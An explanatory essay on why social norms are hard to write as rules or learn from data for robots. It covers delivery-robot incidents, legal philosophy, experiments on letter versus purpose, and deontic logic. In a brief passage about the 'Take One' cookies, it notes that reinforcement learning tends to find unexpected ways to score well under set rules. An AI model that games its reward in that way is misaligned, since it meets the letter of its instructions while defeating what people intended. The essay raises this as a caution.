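# Why Social Norms Are Hard to Formalise for Robots, and Hard to Learn from Data

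## What a social norm is and how a robot can be given one

Social norms are the mostly unwritten rules that members of a community follow and expect one another to follow, such as waiting in line or keeping quiet in a library. People also expect robots that work among them to follow these norms. Engineers can write norms into a robot as explicit rules or have the robot learn them from data. Researchers in robotics and in machine ethics (the study of how machines might act on moral and social standards) disagree about the limits of each approach.

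In MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, a Chicago resident recalls that he rather liked the first delivery robot he saw on his street. Soon afterwards, he was out walking with his family when they had to dodge another one. It felt off to him that they had to move when they were on "the one strip reserved for walking". The companies that run these robots say that they avoid obstacles reliably and cross streets safely. The companies may well be right, but a robot can do both, deliver the meal on time, and still behave in a way that people would find rude in a person pushing a trolley.

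Such encounters will probably become more common. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* cites a forecast of 559,000 automated delivery vehicles worldwide by 2035, up from 28,000 in 2025.

### What makes something a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) offers a definition that distinguishes norms from other things people do in the same way. A norm is an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action A in a context C. An instruction such as "let people on foot go first" counts as a norm only if enough members of the community both follow it and demand that others in the community follow it.

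The first condition is prevalence and the second is normative demand. Many customers in a café put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of each other, so this is a widespread preference rather than a norm. Queueing to order is a norm because customers do it and expect everyone else to do it too. Prevalence usually requires a majority, according to Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017) in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, though the threshold can vary with the community and the type of norm.

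Normative demand comes in degrees, which English expresses with terms ranging from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". In preliminary research by Malle and colleagues, people largely agreed on how to order such terms. Strong demand and high prevalence tend to occur together, but not always. As a norm declines, people may continue to demand behaviour that fewer and fewer of them practise. Many people may also follow a norm that has an obvious practical benefit, even with hardly any pressure to do so.

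Demand also explains why breaking a norm so often brings a sanction, which is a response from others, such as a frown or a fine, that marks the action as a violation. Malle and colleagues nonetheless leave sanctions out of the definition, because a norm can exist even if the community has never needed to punish anyone for breaking it.

The definition requires more of an agent than correct behaviour. An agent has a representation of a norm when it knows that both conditions hold, and it complies with the norm when it tries to follow the instruction because they hold. A delivery robot that stops for pedestrians only because its software classes them as obstacles behaves as the norm requires but does not comply with it. The 2017 chapter also allows for illusory norms, which a person follows in the false belief that everyone else follows them and expects them to be followed.

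The context, C, covers much more than location. Malle and colleagues include the time of day, the type of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role. They asked people to state the prescriptions that applied in everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) gives the example of a voice assistant that is useful because it reads out the weather each morning, but does not yet have a norm of keeping quiet while its owner is asleep.

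A similar case arose in a hospital years before robots became common on pavements. The researcher Bilge Mutlu studied how staff reacted to TUG, a robot that carries supplies along the corridors. *How do people react to a robot colleague?* recounts that TUG's fixed behaviour happened to suit the relaxed post-natal ward, but staff on the busier, more stressful oncology ward found the same behaviour demanding and attention-seeking. One staff member complained that the robot "just barrels right on" where a person would stand aside for patients.

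Norms vary between communities as well as between rooms. Burk Chun, a cofounder of the delivery-robot company Serve Robotics, told Fortune (2025) that people in each city walk and drive in their own way, and that a robot has to learn these habits when it moves there.

### Habits, values and laws

A collective habit can be as widespread as any norm, but people do not demand it of each other. They walk upright, for example, because it suits human anatomy. Values such as fairness or dignity differ from norms because they apply to many kinds of action in many contexts. Fairness may be the reason for having a queue, but it does not specify where a newcomer should stand.

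Laws often overlap with norms, so distinguishing the two takes more care. A law is in force because a legislature enacted it, whether or not people follow it or expect each other to. Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 classes delivery robots as pedestrians. It requires drivers to yield to them at crosswalks and the robots to yield to pedestrians and cyclists. Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* reports that the professor learned of this only after her arrest. "I was under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did," she said.

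Burk Chun, whose company builds such machines, expressed a similar view to Fortune, saying that people have rights to be on sidewalks and robots do not. Under both the statute and the common expectation, the robot should give way to someone on foot, but the two differ on whether it belongs on the sidewalk at all. An engineer who gave a robot only the traffic code would miss the common objection to its being there.

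### Prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions

Norms come in at least three types. A prescription requires an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a permission allows one without requiring it. For a pavement robot, "give way to people on foot" is a prescription, "do not stop on the ramp where the kerb drops" is a prohibition, and "you may wait outside the restaurant" is a permission.

Each type of norm affects a robot's planning at a different point. In the design that Malle and colleagues sketch, a prescription creates a goal, and the strength of the demand sets the goal's priority. A permission confirms a goal the robot already has. The robot stops pursuing a goal if a prohibition covers any step toward it or any of its consequences. Checking every possible plan against every known norm could quickly overwhelm the computer, so Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot work mainly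 from the short list of prescriptions for its current context.

### Writing the rules down

The direct way to give a robot a norm is to state it. Malle and colleagues treat programming as a form of teaching by instruction, in which someone who knows the norm puts it into the machine, often in the form "if C, then A", where C is a context and A is an action. Companies do this routinely, sometimes in response to an accident. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that after delivery robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, one operator began making its machines behave differently near shelters.

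One advantage of a written norm is that people can inspect it. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper from Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University, emphasises that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify an action, even where two norms conflict. An agent that has only learned which action to choose has no such norms to cite.

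But a robot given the rule "if C, then A" still has to recognise when C holds and pick the right form of A, so it can carry out the right norm wrongly. In September 2025 a Serve Robotics machine in West Hollywood repeatedly cut across the path of a man with cerebral palsy who was trying to overtake it on his mobility scooter, then braked, and they collided. The company said that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and making way for them had instead caused the robot to get in his way (CBS News, *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision*, 2025).

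### Learning from behaviour, feedback, simulation or text

People pick up most norms without anyone stating them. By the age of two or three, children readily infer norms from what others do, and Malle and colleagues suspect that spoken instruction in norms is rare. Advocates of machine learning also argue, as Arnold and Scheutz (2023) report in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, that there are too many norms to code by hand, so a robot should learn suitable behaviour from examples. Several methods exist, which differ in what the robot learns from.

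The simplest method is learning from demonstration. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings until the robot can do the task by itself. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes robots learning to insert a key and spread peanut butter this way.

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns from a numerical score, called a reward, instead of from a demonstrator. It tries actions, receives a reward after each, and gradually settles on a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time. Designers can teach it a norm by attaching a penalty to each violation, as in the "normative restraining bolts" that AIhub (2025) describes. The trials can take place in a simulated world so that the robot doesn't upset people while it learns.

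In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches people act and infers what reward their behaviour seems to maximise. It can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns that reward, including in situations it did not observe.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare possible responses or actions and say which is better. Engineers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences, and the system then adjusts its policy to score well with that model. Developers use this method to fine-tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One could apply it to norms by asking people to compare ways of acting in a described situation.

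Language models are another source of norms, because their training text contains much of what people have written about how to behave. Roboticists first used them for planning. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces this use to SayCan, a system that Google researchers released in 2022. In SayCan, a language model broke a request to clean up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag and going to the spill, and the robot's other software then had to carry out each step.

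That division of labour has begun to shift. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and tested them on ten household and light industrial tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the models wrote and ran code while a separate controller kept the robot upright. Every model could walk the robot to its goal without moving a package, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. The benchmark scores physical results, such as a box resting on the correct shelf, so it measures the part of the job that the Chicago delivery robot could already do.

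### The two difficulties

Arnold and Scheutz, who study human–robot interaction at Tufts, argue that neither written rules nor data will be enough alone, and they favour combining the two. Their argument is based on what they call the spirit of a norm, the often unstated criteria for following it as circumstances change. They write that this spirit is a "logistical challenge" to anyone formalising rules and a "socially pragmatic challenge" to reliance on data and training, whether in simulation or in the wild.

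The logistical difficulty is that somebody has to write each norm in a form a machine can use, check it, connect its terms to what the robot's sensors detect, and revise it as new exceptions come to light. One view is that adding further qualifications to the wording may still not capture the norm's spirit.

The socially pragmatic difficulty concerns how norms get their meaning. People work out what a norm requires by applying it to one another, giving reasons for it and sometimes disputing them. Arnold and Scheutz hold that recorded behaviour may contain none of this. A data set can pair every action with the praise or blame that followed and still omit why people enforced the norm on one occasion but not on another.

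## The letter and the spirit of a norm

The letter of a norm is what its wording literally requires. Its spirit is the unstated reasons, limits and priorities that competent people use to apply it in a new situation. A driver who followed only the letter of "stop at a red light" would wait indefinitely at a light stuck on red and ignore a police officer waving traffic through. Most drivers would do neither, although few have ever heard anyone list the exceptions.

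In AI Magazine, Arnold and Scheutz place the spirit of a norm between prevalence and normative demand. The spirit is whatever a community most wants to uphold in a norm. It keeps compliance steady but lets people adjust when relationships, facts or needs change.

### The argument

Arnold and Scheutz start from the observation that norms have unstated limits. A passenger who offers an elderly person a seat and then stays in it has not followed the norm. Neither has someone who obeys "stay behind the line" on a subway platform by standing between the line and the track.

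Competent people understand such limits without being told. When a fire alarm goes off in a supermarket, shoppers leave the queue, and anyone who kept their place would seem oblivious rather than polite. People can also explain why a norm has lapsed or begun to apply. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a bartender who has to bring a child into a rowdy bar briefly. Customers who usually swear can see why they should stop, and can tell a newcomer why.

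The next premise, aimed at rule-writers, is that no list of conditions covers all of a norm's limits. An engineer could add "unless there is a fire alarm" to the queueing rule, but a flood would then need another clause. More detail does not always help, either. A robot might do worse with a shop threshold defined to the inch than with a vague one.

Arnold and Scheutz also describe a medical emergency in a library. The paramedics may talk as loudly as they need to, and everyone else should stay out of their way, both in the library and in the office and bookshop they carry the patient through. But an electrician making a critical repair to the building's circuits should keep working. A rule that everyone stops for paramedics would wrongly stop the electrician, and an exception for electricians wouldn't cover the next person doing urgent safety work. The reason for the norm explains why a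 bookseller should make way and the electrician should carry on, but the norm's wording leaves that reason out.

The last premise concerns machine learning. A record of past conduct lacks the reasons behind praise and blame, and it cannot include situations that have not yet arisen. Arnold and Scheutz therefore want robots to learn explicit norms that people can question and revise.

The argument depends mostly on its premises about lists and data, and both need some qualification. People cannot list every exception to their norms either, so an incomplete list matters only if its gaps cause trouble in practice. The premise about data concerns records of actions and reactions, and it is weaker for written text, in which people constantly explain and dispute their norms.

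### A shop, a hospital and a street corner

Arnold and Scheutz apply the idea to three settings. In the first, a robot like Marty, which some grocery stores have introduced, moves among shoppers. Its norms may compete when it has to decide whether to keep cleaning during a medical emergency, when it might block a walkway. Its norms also have boundaries, since expectations differ on either side of the tills. The hardest part is that norms have implicit purposes, such as fairness. If the staff let one customer jump the queue, others will see it and may infer they can do the same. A robot that helped with the queue would therefore have to consider how other customers would interpret any exception it made.

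The norms in a hospital corridor are mostly about greeting people and moving around them. A delivery robot should respond when a visitor speaks to it, but stopping in the middle of a busy corridor is a poor way to do it. It should be friendly to children, but not play a game with them while other people are trying to get to appointments. Each norm is simple on its own, but the robot has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

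The street corner comes from a real event. On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street. A Starship Technologies delivery robot was sitting on the kerb ramp she needed to get onto the pavement. As she recounted in CityLab (2019), it did not cross with the other pedestrians or move as the walk signal ended. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She got out by forcing her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway.

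Martines (2019) reports in *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard* that the university paused testing about two hours after the wheelchair user described the hazard on Twitter. Another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, told Martines that she had once been stuck behind a Starship robot in a curb cut for three light cycles.

According to Arnold and Scheutz, the norms of waiting for a clear signal and keeping a reasonable distance have an unstated limit, which is that nobody should wait in a place that is another person's only way through. Ackerman's explanation fits this reading. In a tweet that Food On Demand reproduced, she described the robot as waiting until it sensed a safe time to cross, which would mean that its caution trapped her. However, a robot that had failed to detect that the road was clear would have looked the same to her, and that would be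 a fault in its sensing rather than in how it applied a norm.

Pittsburgh had already required Starship to meet an accessibility programme before it would issue permits, because officials were particularly worried about wheelchair users. Robots still stopped on the ramps, even though people had raised the general concern in advance. After the incident, Starship changed its map of that intersection to leave more room and began reviewing others. The university resumed the tests after the company adjusted its software, and the service was running by January 2020, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

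An engineer can write "do not wait on a curb cut" once a robot has trapped somebody by waiting on one. The case is good evidence that rule-writers overlook limits beforehand, but weaker evidence that they cannot add them later. Adding them later requires someone to get stuck first, and it leaves other cases open. Girma (2020), who travels with a guide dog, met a delivery robot and hoped it would identify a pedestrian and roll away. The robot stayed where it was, and a rule about curb cuts does not cover encounters with guide dogs.

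### Obeying a rule and annoying everyone

A robot can also miss the spirit of a norm without breaking its letter. Arnold and Scheutz describe a shopper who brings twelve items to a "12 items or less" checkout, all giant cases of bottles or cleaning goods. The shopper has obeyed the sign, but the people behind will roll their eyes because they are waiting as long as they would in any other queue.

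Their other example is an unattended plate of cookies with a sign that reads "Take One". Colleagues who each take a cookie have complied. The host who then takes back the dish with all the remaining cookies has also technically complied, because it is one dish. Arnold and Scheutz connect this to reinforcement learning, which is good at finding unexpected ways to score well under the rules its designers set.

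Following the letter of a norm while violating its spirit is hard to correct because people react to it differently than to an ordinary violation. Suppose a moderator asks someone who keeps interrupting to stop talking so that another person can finish. Later the moderator invites him to comment, and he shakes his head with his lips pressed shut. Nobody will fine or reprimand him, but the others will think him churlish and perhaps trust him less. A robot that watched only for complaints or penalties could keep behaving this way without detecting anything wrong.

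### No vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued about letter and spirit for decades, often using an example from Hart (1958), *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Logic cannot settle the doubtful cases, so somebody has to decide whether the word "vehicle" applies. But Hart thought general words must have some settled core, because otherwise people could not communicate rules.

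Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with a counterexample. He asked whether the rule against vehicles in the park would forbid local patriots from mounting a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal there as a memorial. He thought that even the easy cases are easy only because people can see what the rule is for. Nobody needs to ask whether it treats Fords and Cadillacs differently, because a noisy car of any make would disturb the quiet and endanger people on foot.

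Fuller imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the first man slept, yet Fuller suggested that a judge might fine the second and release the first without being unfaithful to the law.

The spirit of a norm is a different problem from vagueness. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller used the truck to attack Hart's core, not the penumbra. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, so a sharper definition would not help. "Twelve items" is not vague either, and the shopper with the giant cases counted correctly. An engineer could make every term in a norm exact and still have this problem.

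Spirit also differs from purpose, although the two overlap. Fuller used "purpose" to mean what a reasonable person would take a rule to be for. Schauer stresses that this is not the same as what the drafters had in mind. That makes the idea easier to apply to social norms, most of which never had drafters.

But a robot that knew the purpose of every norm would still need to know which norm should give way when they conflict. Bregant (2018), in *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment*, mentions someone who drives across the park to get an injured person to hospital sooner. That car is as noisy and dangerous as any other, so the rule's purpose is a reason to keep it out. Many people would let it through anyway, because they think saving a life matters more than a safe and quiet park. The spirit of a norm, as Arnold and Scheutz use the term, includes how it ranks against other norms.

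### How people judge in experiments

Hart and Fuller relied on their own intuitions, whereas Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) asked other people in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*. In one study they gave 200 volunteers four rules, including "no shoes in the house", along with the reason for each. The cases varied independently in whether someone violated a rule's wording and whether they defeated its purpose, which for the shoe rule was keeping the house clean.

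| What the person did | Illustration from the shoe rule | Estimated share who judged the rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the wording and defeated the purpose | Wore dirty boots indoors | 93% |
| Broke the wording only | Tried on brand-new shoes indoors | 62% |
| Defeated the purpose only | Walked in with muddy bare feet | 22% |
| Neither | Walked in with clean bare feet | 4% |

Both wording and purpose affected the answers, but wording mattered more. The 22% figure also fits the shopper with twelve giant cases, who follows the wording of the express lane rule but defeats its purpose. Most people would probably not say this shopper broke the rule, even if they were annoyed.

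The preference for wording depended on whether participants were also asked about blame. In a later study of 364 people, those who also judged whether the person deserved moral blame rated breaches of only a rule's wording as clearer violations than breaches of only its purpose (4.58 against 3.45 on a seven-point scale). Those who were not asked about blame rated the two about the same (3.46 and 3.54).

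Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations. People's concept of a rule may include both its wording and its purpose. Or it may include only the wording, but people are reluctant to say that a blameless person broke a rule unless they can say separately that the person did nothing wrong. The study recruited volunteers through social media, and many had legal training, so the exact percentages may not hold for shoppers and pedestrians.

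Another of their results supports the distinction between purpose and spirit, although they did not design the study to test it. They told 272 people that a restaurant owner had banned dogs to stop them bothering customers. Participants thought a quiet dog in a purse and a guide dog would bother customers about equally little. Yet 90% said the quiet dog's owner broke the rule, while only 48% said the person with the guide dog did. The rule's purpose cannot explain that difference. Many participants probably gave weight to another norm, that a blind person may bring a guide dog.

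Children reason along similar lines. Arnold and Scheutz cite a 2019 paper by Bregant, Wellbery and Shaw for the claim that children focus more on the spirit of a principle as they get older. In one experiment on this question, described in her 2018 thesis, Bregant showed 76 children aged 4 to 10 a video about a rule that nobody may take home more than four library books. The teachers explain that more will not fit in a backpack, so books get lost or dirty. A boy called Timmy takes six, two of them for a sick friend. In one version he has brought an extra-large backpack that holds them all.

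Without the large backpack, every child said that Timmy broke the rule and should miss recess. With it, 92% still said that he broke the rule, but only one child out of 37 wanted him punished. Older children were slightly more forgiving when Timmy had the large backpack and slightly harsher when he did not. But even the youngest judged the two cases differently, so the change with age is smaller than Arnold and Scheutz's summary suggests.

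Bregant always asked the children about punishment before asking whether Timmy broke the rule. Given what Struchiner and colleagues found, this order may have made the children more willing to say that he broke it. Still, they clearly answered the two questions differently. A robot that treated "this breaks the rule" and "people will object to this" as the same judgement would misjudge both the boy with the backpack and the shopper with the giant cases.

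This evidence has an important limit, because the researchers told participants the purpose of each rule. The results show that people use a purpose once they know it, but don't show whether people can work it out for themselves in an unfamiliar place, as Arnold and Scheutz would ask a robot to do.

### Is "spirit" too vague to build or measure?

An engineer might object that the spirit of a norm does not specify anything. They might add that if "spirit" means whatever competent people would do, then any mistake by a robot counts as missing the spirit, and no evidence could disprove the claim that rules cannot capture it.

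The experiments suggest a way around the circularity. Researchers could write new cases, collect people's judgements, and only then check whether a robot's rules or learned policy gives the same answers. A robot that did well on cases its designers had never seen would be evidence against Arnold and Scheutz. The test couldn't score answers as right or wrong in cases like the guide dog, where people split almost evenly. It could show at most whether the robot recognises that people disagree.

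Building the ability is harder than testing for it. Arnold and Scheutz accept this, and describe most of the learning problems they set out as open research challenges. Their earlier paper, *Extended Norms* (2022), argues that a norm need not be encoded entirely in the robot, which would make the task somewhat easier. People and machines may have to negotiate what a norm requires as they work together. That seems reasonable for a hospital robot that can ask a nurse where to wait, but it would have been of little use to Ackerman, who had only until the light changed.

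### Excuses

The other objection is that a robot open to the spirit of a norm is also open to excuses. Arnold and Scheutz raise this problem themselves, using a classic theory of juvenile delinquency. *Techniques of Neutralization* (Sykes and Matza, 1957) tries to explain why young people break laws they seem to believe in. Many delinquents admire honest people and feel guilty when caught.

Sykes and Matza's answer starts from the same observation as Arnold and Scheutz's argument, that norms are "qualified guides for action", limited by time, place, persons and circumstances. The norm against killing, for example, does not protect an enemy soldier in combat but does protect him once he is a prisoner. Criminal law has similar qualifications, such as self-defence and necessity. Sykes and Matza argue that delinquents extend these defences further than the law or most other people would accept.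 They call these extended defences techniques of neutralisation. The justification often comes before the act, and lets someone break a norm while still believing in it.

There are five techniques:

- Denial of responsibility: bad companions or unloving parents made me do it.
- Denial of injury: I only borrowed the car.
- Denial of the victim: the teacher was unfair and deserved the vandalism.
- Condemnation of the condemners: the people accusing me are hypocrites.
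- Appeal to higher loyalties: my friends needed me, and they come before the law.

Arnold and Scheutz imagine a hospital robot that has to uphold infection rules and hears people's reasons for ignoring them. A visitor might say that a minute without a mask won't hurt anyone, or that a dying relative needs to see them now. The first reason takes the form of a denial of injury and the second an appeal to higher loyalties, but either could be a good reason if it is true. The robot therefore cannot tell a real exception from an excuse by the kind of reason given. It has to check the facts and know which norm should take priority.

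Bregant's story about Timmy contains both kinds of reason. The large backpack supports the claim that the books won't be harmed, and nearly all the children accepted it. The sick friend, who appears in both versions, is an appeal to loyalty. When Timmy had no large backpack, every child still wanted him to miss recess, so his good motive did not excuse him in the children's eyes. In a follow-up, Bregant told 65 children that the books had stayed clean in both versions, though without the large backpack this was pure luck. They still disapproved much more of the boy who had been lucky, so the good outcome did not excuse him either.

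There are also reasons to stick to the letter even when an exception might be justified. Struchiner and colleagues, drawing on Schauer's earlier work, note that following the wording is quick, takes little effort, and lets other people predict what will happen. Someone who judges every case on its merits may also make more mistakes overall than someone who follows a simple rule. That risk is probably greater for a robot that cannot check a stranger's story.

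Arnold and Scheutz therefore want robots to have a limited competence with norms and to make its limits clear. A grocery robot should not try to reason about medical protocols, although a doctor helping a customer who has fainted may have to. They report that some critics would keep explicit moral reasoning out of robots altogether, partly because a bad actor could exploit it. Arnold and Scheutz reply that a bad actor can exploit a robot without norms just as easily.

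This shows at most that removing the norms offers no protection, not how readily a robot that has them should give way. That probably depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a delivery robot moves off a ramp for someone who turns out not to need it, the meal arrives a few seconds late, but if a hospital robot lets a visitor skip the infection rules because of a false story, a patient could become seriously ill.

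## Turning a social rule into a formula

A robot needs a norm in a form it can compute with before it can weigh that norm against an excuse or another norm. A formal specification states a norm in a language with exact meaning, so software can check whether a plan would break it. Arnold and Scheutz work through the everyday norm that if someone asks you the way and you know it, you should tell them.

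Most adults follow this norm without thinking about it. To write it down, an engineer has to decide what situation it covers, which facts define that situation, whether telling is obligatory or merely allowed, how strongly people demand it, and how long the demand lasts.

### Context, predicates and operator

Here is a first attempt, in which *i* is the person asking (the inquirer), *r* is the robot and *p* is the place:

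Asks(i, r, p) ∧ Knows(r, p) → O(Tells(r, i, p))

The symbol ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if … then", and O means "it is obligatory that". Asks, Knows and Tells are predicates, which are true or false of whatever stands in the brackets. The formula means that if someone asks the robot the way to a place and the robot knows it, the robot ought to tell them. Arnold and Scheutz give a similar formula with the added condition that the situation is "normal", which stands in for a long list of exceptions.

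They describe the context as an inquirer who intends to find out how to get somewhere and a responder who gives directions if they know them. The context doesn't specify a location, because people ask the way in hotel lobbies, in car parks and over the phone. The roles matter because a robot that overhears one pedestrian asking another is not the responder, and it might seem rude if it answered. In the formula, the *r* inside Asks limits the norm to questions addressed to the robot.

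The predicate Asks could refer to someone's words or to their intention. If it is true only when a person utters a question, it excludes a visitor who tells the robot, "I can't find the station." If it is true whenever a person wants the robot to tell them the way, it includes that visitor but excludes a teacher who asks a pupil the way as a test, since the teacher already knows it. The second reading is closer to what Arnold and Scheutz mean, but it requires the robot to work out what people want.

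Tells is just as complicated. According to Arnold and Scheutz, the responder should be truthful, admit to being unsure about part of the route, and check that the inquirer has understood. Someone with a hearing impairment may need written directions, and a child may need company on the way if the place is close. But the responder doesn't have to get into the inquirer's car, and may give up on someone who keeps asking without listening. An engineer could leave all this to the software that carries out Tells. The formula would stay short, but people could no longer read it to find out what the robot is supposed to do.

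The next choice is the operator. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, usually starts from O and defines the other operators with it. Using ¬ for "not", an action A is forbidden if omitting it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden:

F(A) = O(¬A)

P(A) = ¬O(¬A)

Logicians define these symbols in terms of possible worlds, which are all the ways things could go, and count some of those worlds as acceptable. An action is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, forbidden if it happens in none, and permitted if it happens in at least one. Under our norm, giving directions is obligatory, deliberately sending someone the wrong way is forbidden, and walking with them is permitted.

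Everyday speech often doesn't make clear which operator applies. Olson notes that "You don't have to cook" could mean that cooking is optional or that the speaker would rather you didn't. Olson's notation can simply record that cooking is not obligatory, which fits both readings. A robot that immediately took such remarks as permission would sometimes do what the speaker was politely trying to prevent.

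### From an arrow to a number

The formula above has the general form C → D(A), where C is a context, A is an action and D is any of the deontic operators. Malle and colleagues first discuss this form, then move away from it because of the arrow. In elementary logic, "if C, then X" counts as true whenever C is false. So when nobody is asking the robot for directions, the rule "if someone asks the robot for directions, it ought to lie" counts as true.

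Putting the operator in front of the whole conditional, as in O(C → A), also causes a problem, because doing anything impermissible would then commit us to everything, as the philosopher McNamara (2010) points out. For example, if a robot must not block a ramp, it follows that the conditional "if the robot blocks a ramp, it plays loud music" ought to be true.

Malle and colleagues suggest writing the norm as D(A, C) instead, where the operator D relates an action A directly to a context C. The directions norm becomes an obligation to tell someone the way, given that they have asked and the robot knows it. This formula has no arrow, so absurd norms no longer come out true when the street is empty and nobody has asked.

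This still treats every obligation as equally strong. Their last step is therefore to let D take a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. Giving directions might score 0.85, for example, and paying for a coffee close to 1.

There is good evidence that English speakers share a scale of this kind. Malle, in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, ran four studies on the words people use for norms. In the last one, participants imagined that someone was teaching them the norms of a community they were joining. For each word the teacher used, they rated how strongly the community wanted or opposed a behaviour, from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"). The 190 people included in the analysis distinguished most clearly between the terms below.

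| Prescription | Mean rating | Prohibition | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested | 5.36 | Frowned upon | 4.25 |
| Encouraged | 6.31 | Objectionable | 5.89 |
| Called for | 7.31 | Unacceptable | 7.31 |
| Expected | 8.87 | Barred | 9.47 |
| Required | 10.30 | Forbidden | 10.58 |

An engineer could rescale the prescription ratings to the upper half of the 0-to-1 scale, which would put "expected" at about 0.89 and "called for" at about 0.82. But Malle leaves open whether the distances between terms are meaningful or only their order. If only the order is meaningful, a robot can rank norms by strength, but it cannot determine whether breaking two weak norms is worse than breaking one strong one.

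The formula also needs to represent prevalence. Malle and colleagues mention a proposal to do this with a confidence interval around the estimate of demand, with a narrow interval for a highly prevalent norm. The interval helps distinguish disagreement from agreement that an action is optional. If half a community demands an action and the other half forbids it, the average is 0.5, the same as for an action everyone considers optional, but the interval is much wider.

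The interval is a questionable measure of how many people follow a norm, though, because confidence intervals narrow as data accumulate, even if nobody's behaviour changes. If people still demand a declining norm but seldom practise it, a robot that had questioned enough of them would have a high estimate and a narrow interval, and would wrongly conclude that most people follow the norm. It seems safer to store prevalence as a separate number.

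### When the robot has already broken a rule

Many social norms are about what to do after breaking another one. A waiter who reaches for a plate while the diner is still eating should apologise. Philosophers call such norms contrary-to-duty obligations, and a robot that makes mistakes around people will need many of them. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that simple deontic logic cannot adequately represent them.

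Suppose that a hospital robot is bringing supplies to a patient's room, and that four things are true:

1. The robot ought to wait outside.
2. It ought to be that if the robot waits outside, it stays silent.
3. If the robot does not wait outside, it ought to announce itself.
4. The robot does not wait outside.

These sentences seem compatible. A robot waiting in the corridor has no reason to disturb anyone, while one that comes in without speaking might frighten the patient. Let *w* stand for "the robot waits outside" and *a* for "the robot announces itself", and treat staying silent as ¬*a*.

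| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(w) | First sentence |
| 2 | O(w → ¬a) | Second sentence |
| 3 | ¬w → O(a) | Third sentence |
| 4 | ¬w | Fourth sentence |
| 5 | O(w) → O(¬a) | Line 2, because O distributes over "if … then" |
| 6 | O(¬a) | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O(a) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | O(a) ∧ O(¬a) | Lines 6 and 7 |

In line 8, the robot both ought to announce itself and ought not to. This contradicts an axiom of standard deontic logic, that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way could prove that it ought to do anything at all.

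The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* derives the same contradiction from a broken promise and reviews several repairs. Dropping the axiom removes the formal contradiction but leaves the robot with two opposite duties. In this family of logics, one such conflict is enough to make every action both obligatory and forbidden.

Another repair is to rewrite line 3 as O(¬w → a), which has the same shape as line 2 and blocks the contradiction. But O(w) alone implies this new line, and it also implies "it ought to be that if the robot does not wait outside, it plays the trumpet", so the formula no longer captures anything specific about announcing.

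Rewriting line 2 as w → O(¬a) is no better, because the new formula follows from line 4 alone. O(w) and O(a) also still hold, and together they imply that the robot ought to both wait outside and announce itself, which nobody who agreed with the four sentences would accept.

### More elaborate repairs

Carmo and Jones (2002) separate ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally the robot ought to wait outside in silence, but given that it has decided to go in, it actually ought to announce itself. The two duties no longer clash because they are of different kinds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. For an engineer the second objection is more serious, though the robot could act on the actual obligations and keep the ideal ones as a record of what went wrong.

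A more common approach defines the two-place form exactly by ranking outcomes. The best outcome is that the robot waits in silence. Going in and announcing itself ranks lower, and going in unannounced ranks lower still. An action is obligatory in a context if it happens in the best outcomes that fit that context. So the robot ought to stay silent if it waits and announce itself if it goes in, and these obligations don't contradict each other.

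This also has a drawback, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* explains. The best outcome overall is still the one in which the robot waits in silence, so a robot that has gone in cannot conclude, without qualification, that it ought to announce itself. The inference it cannot make, from a conditional duty and a true condition to an unconditional duty, is called factual detachment.

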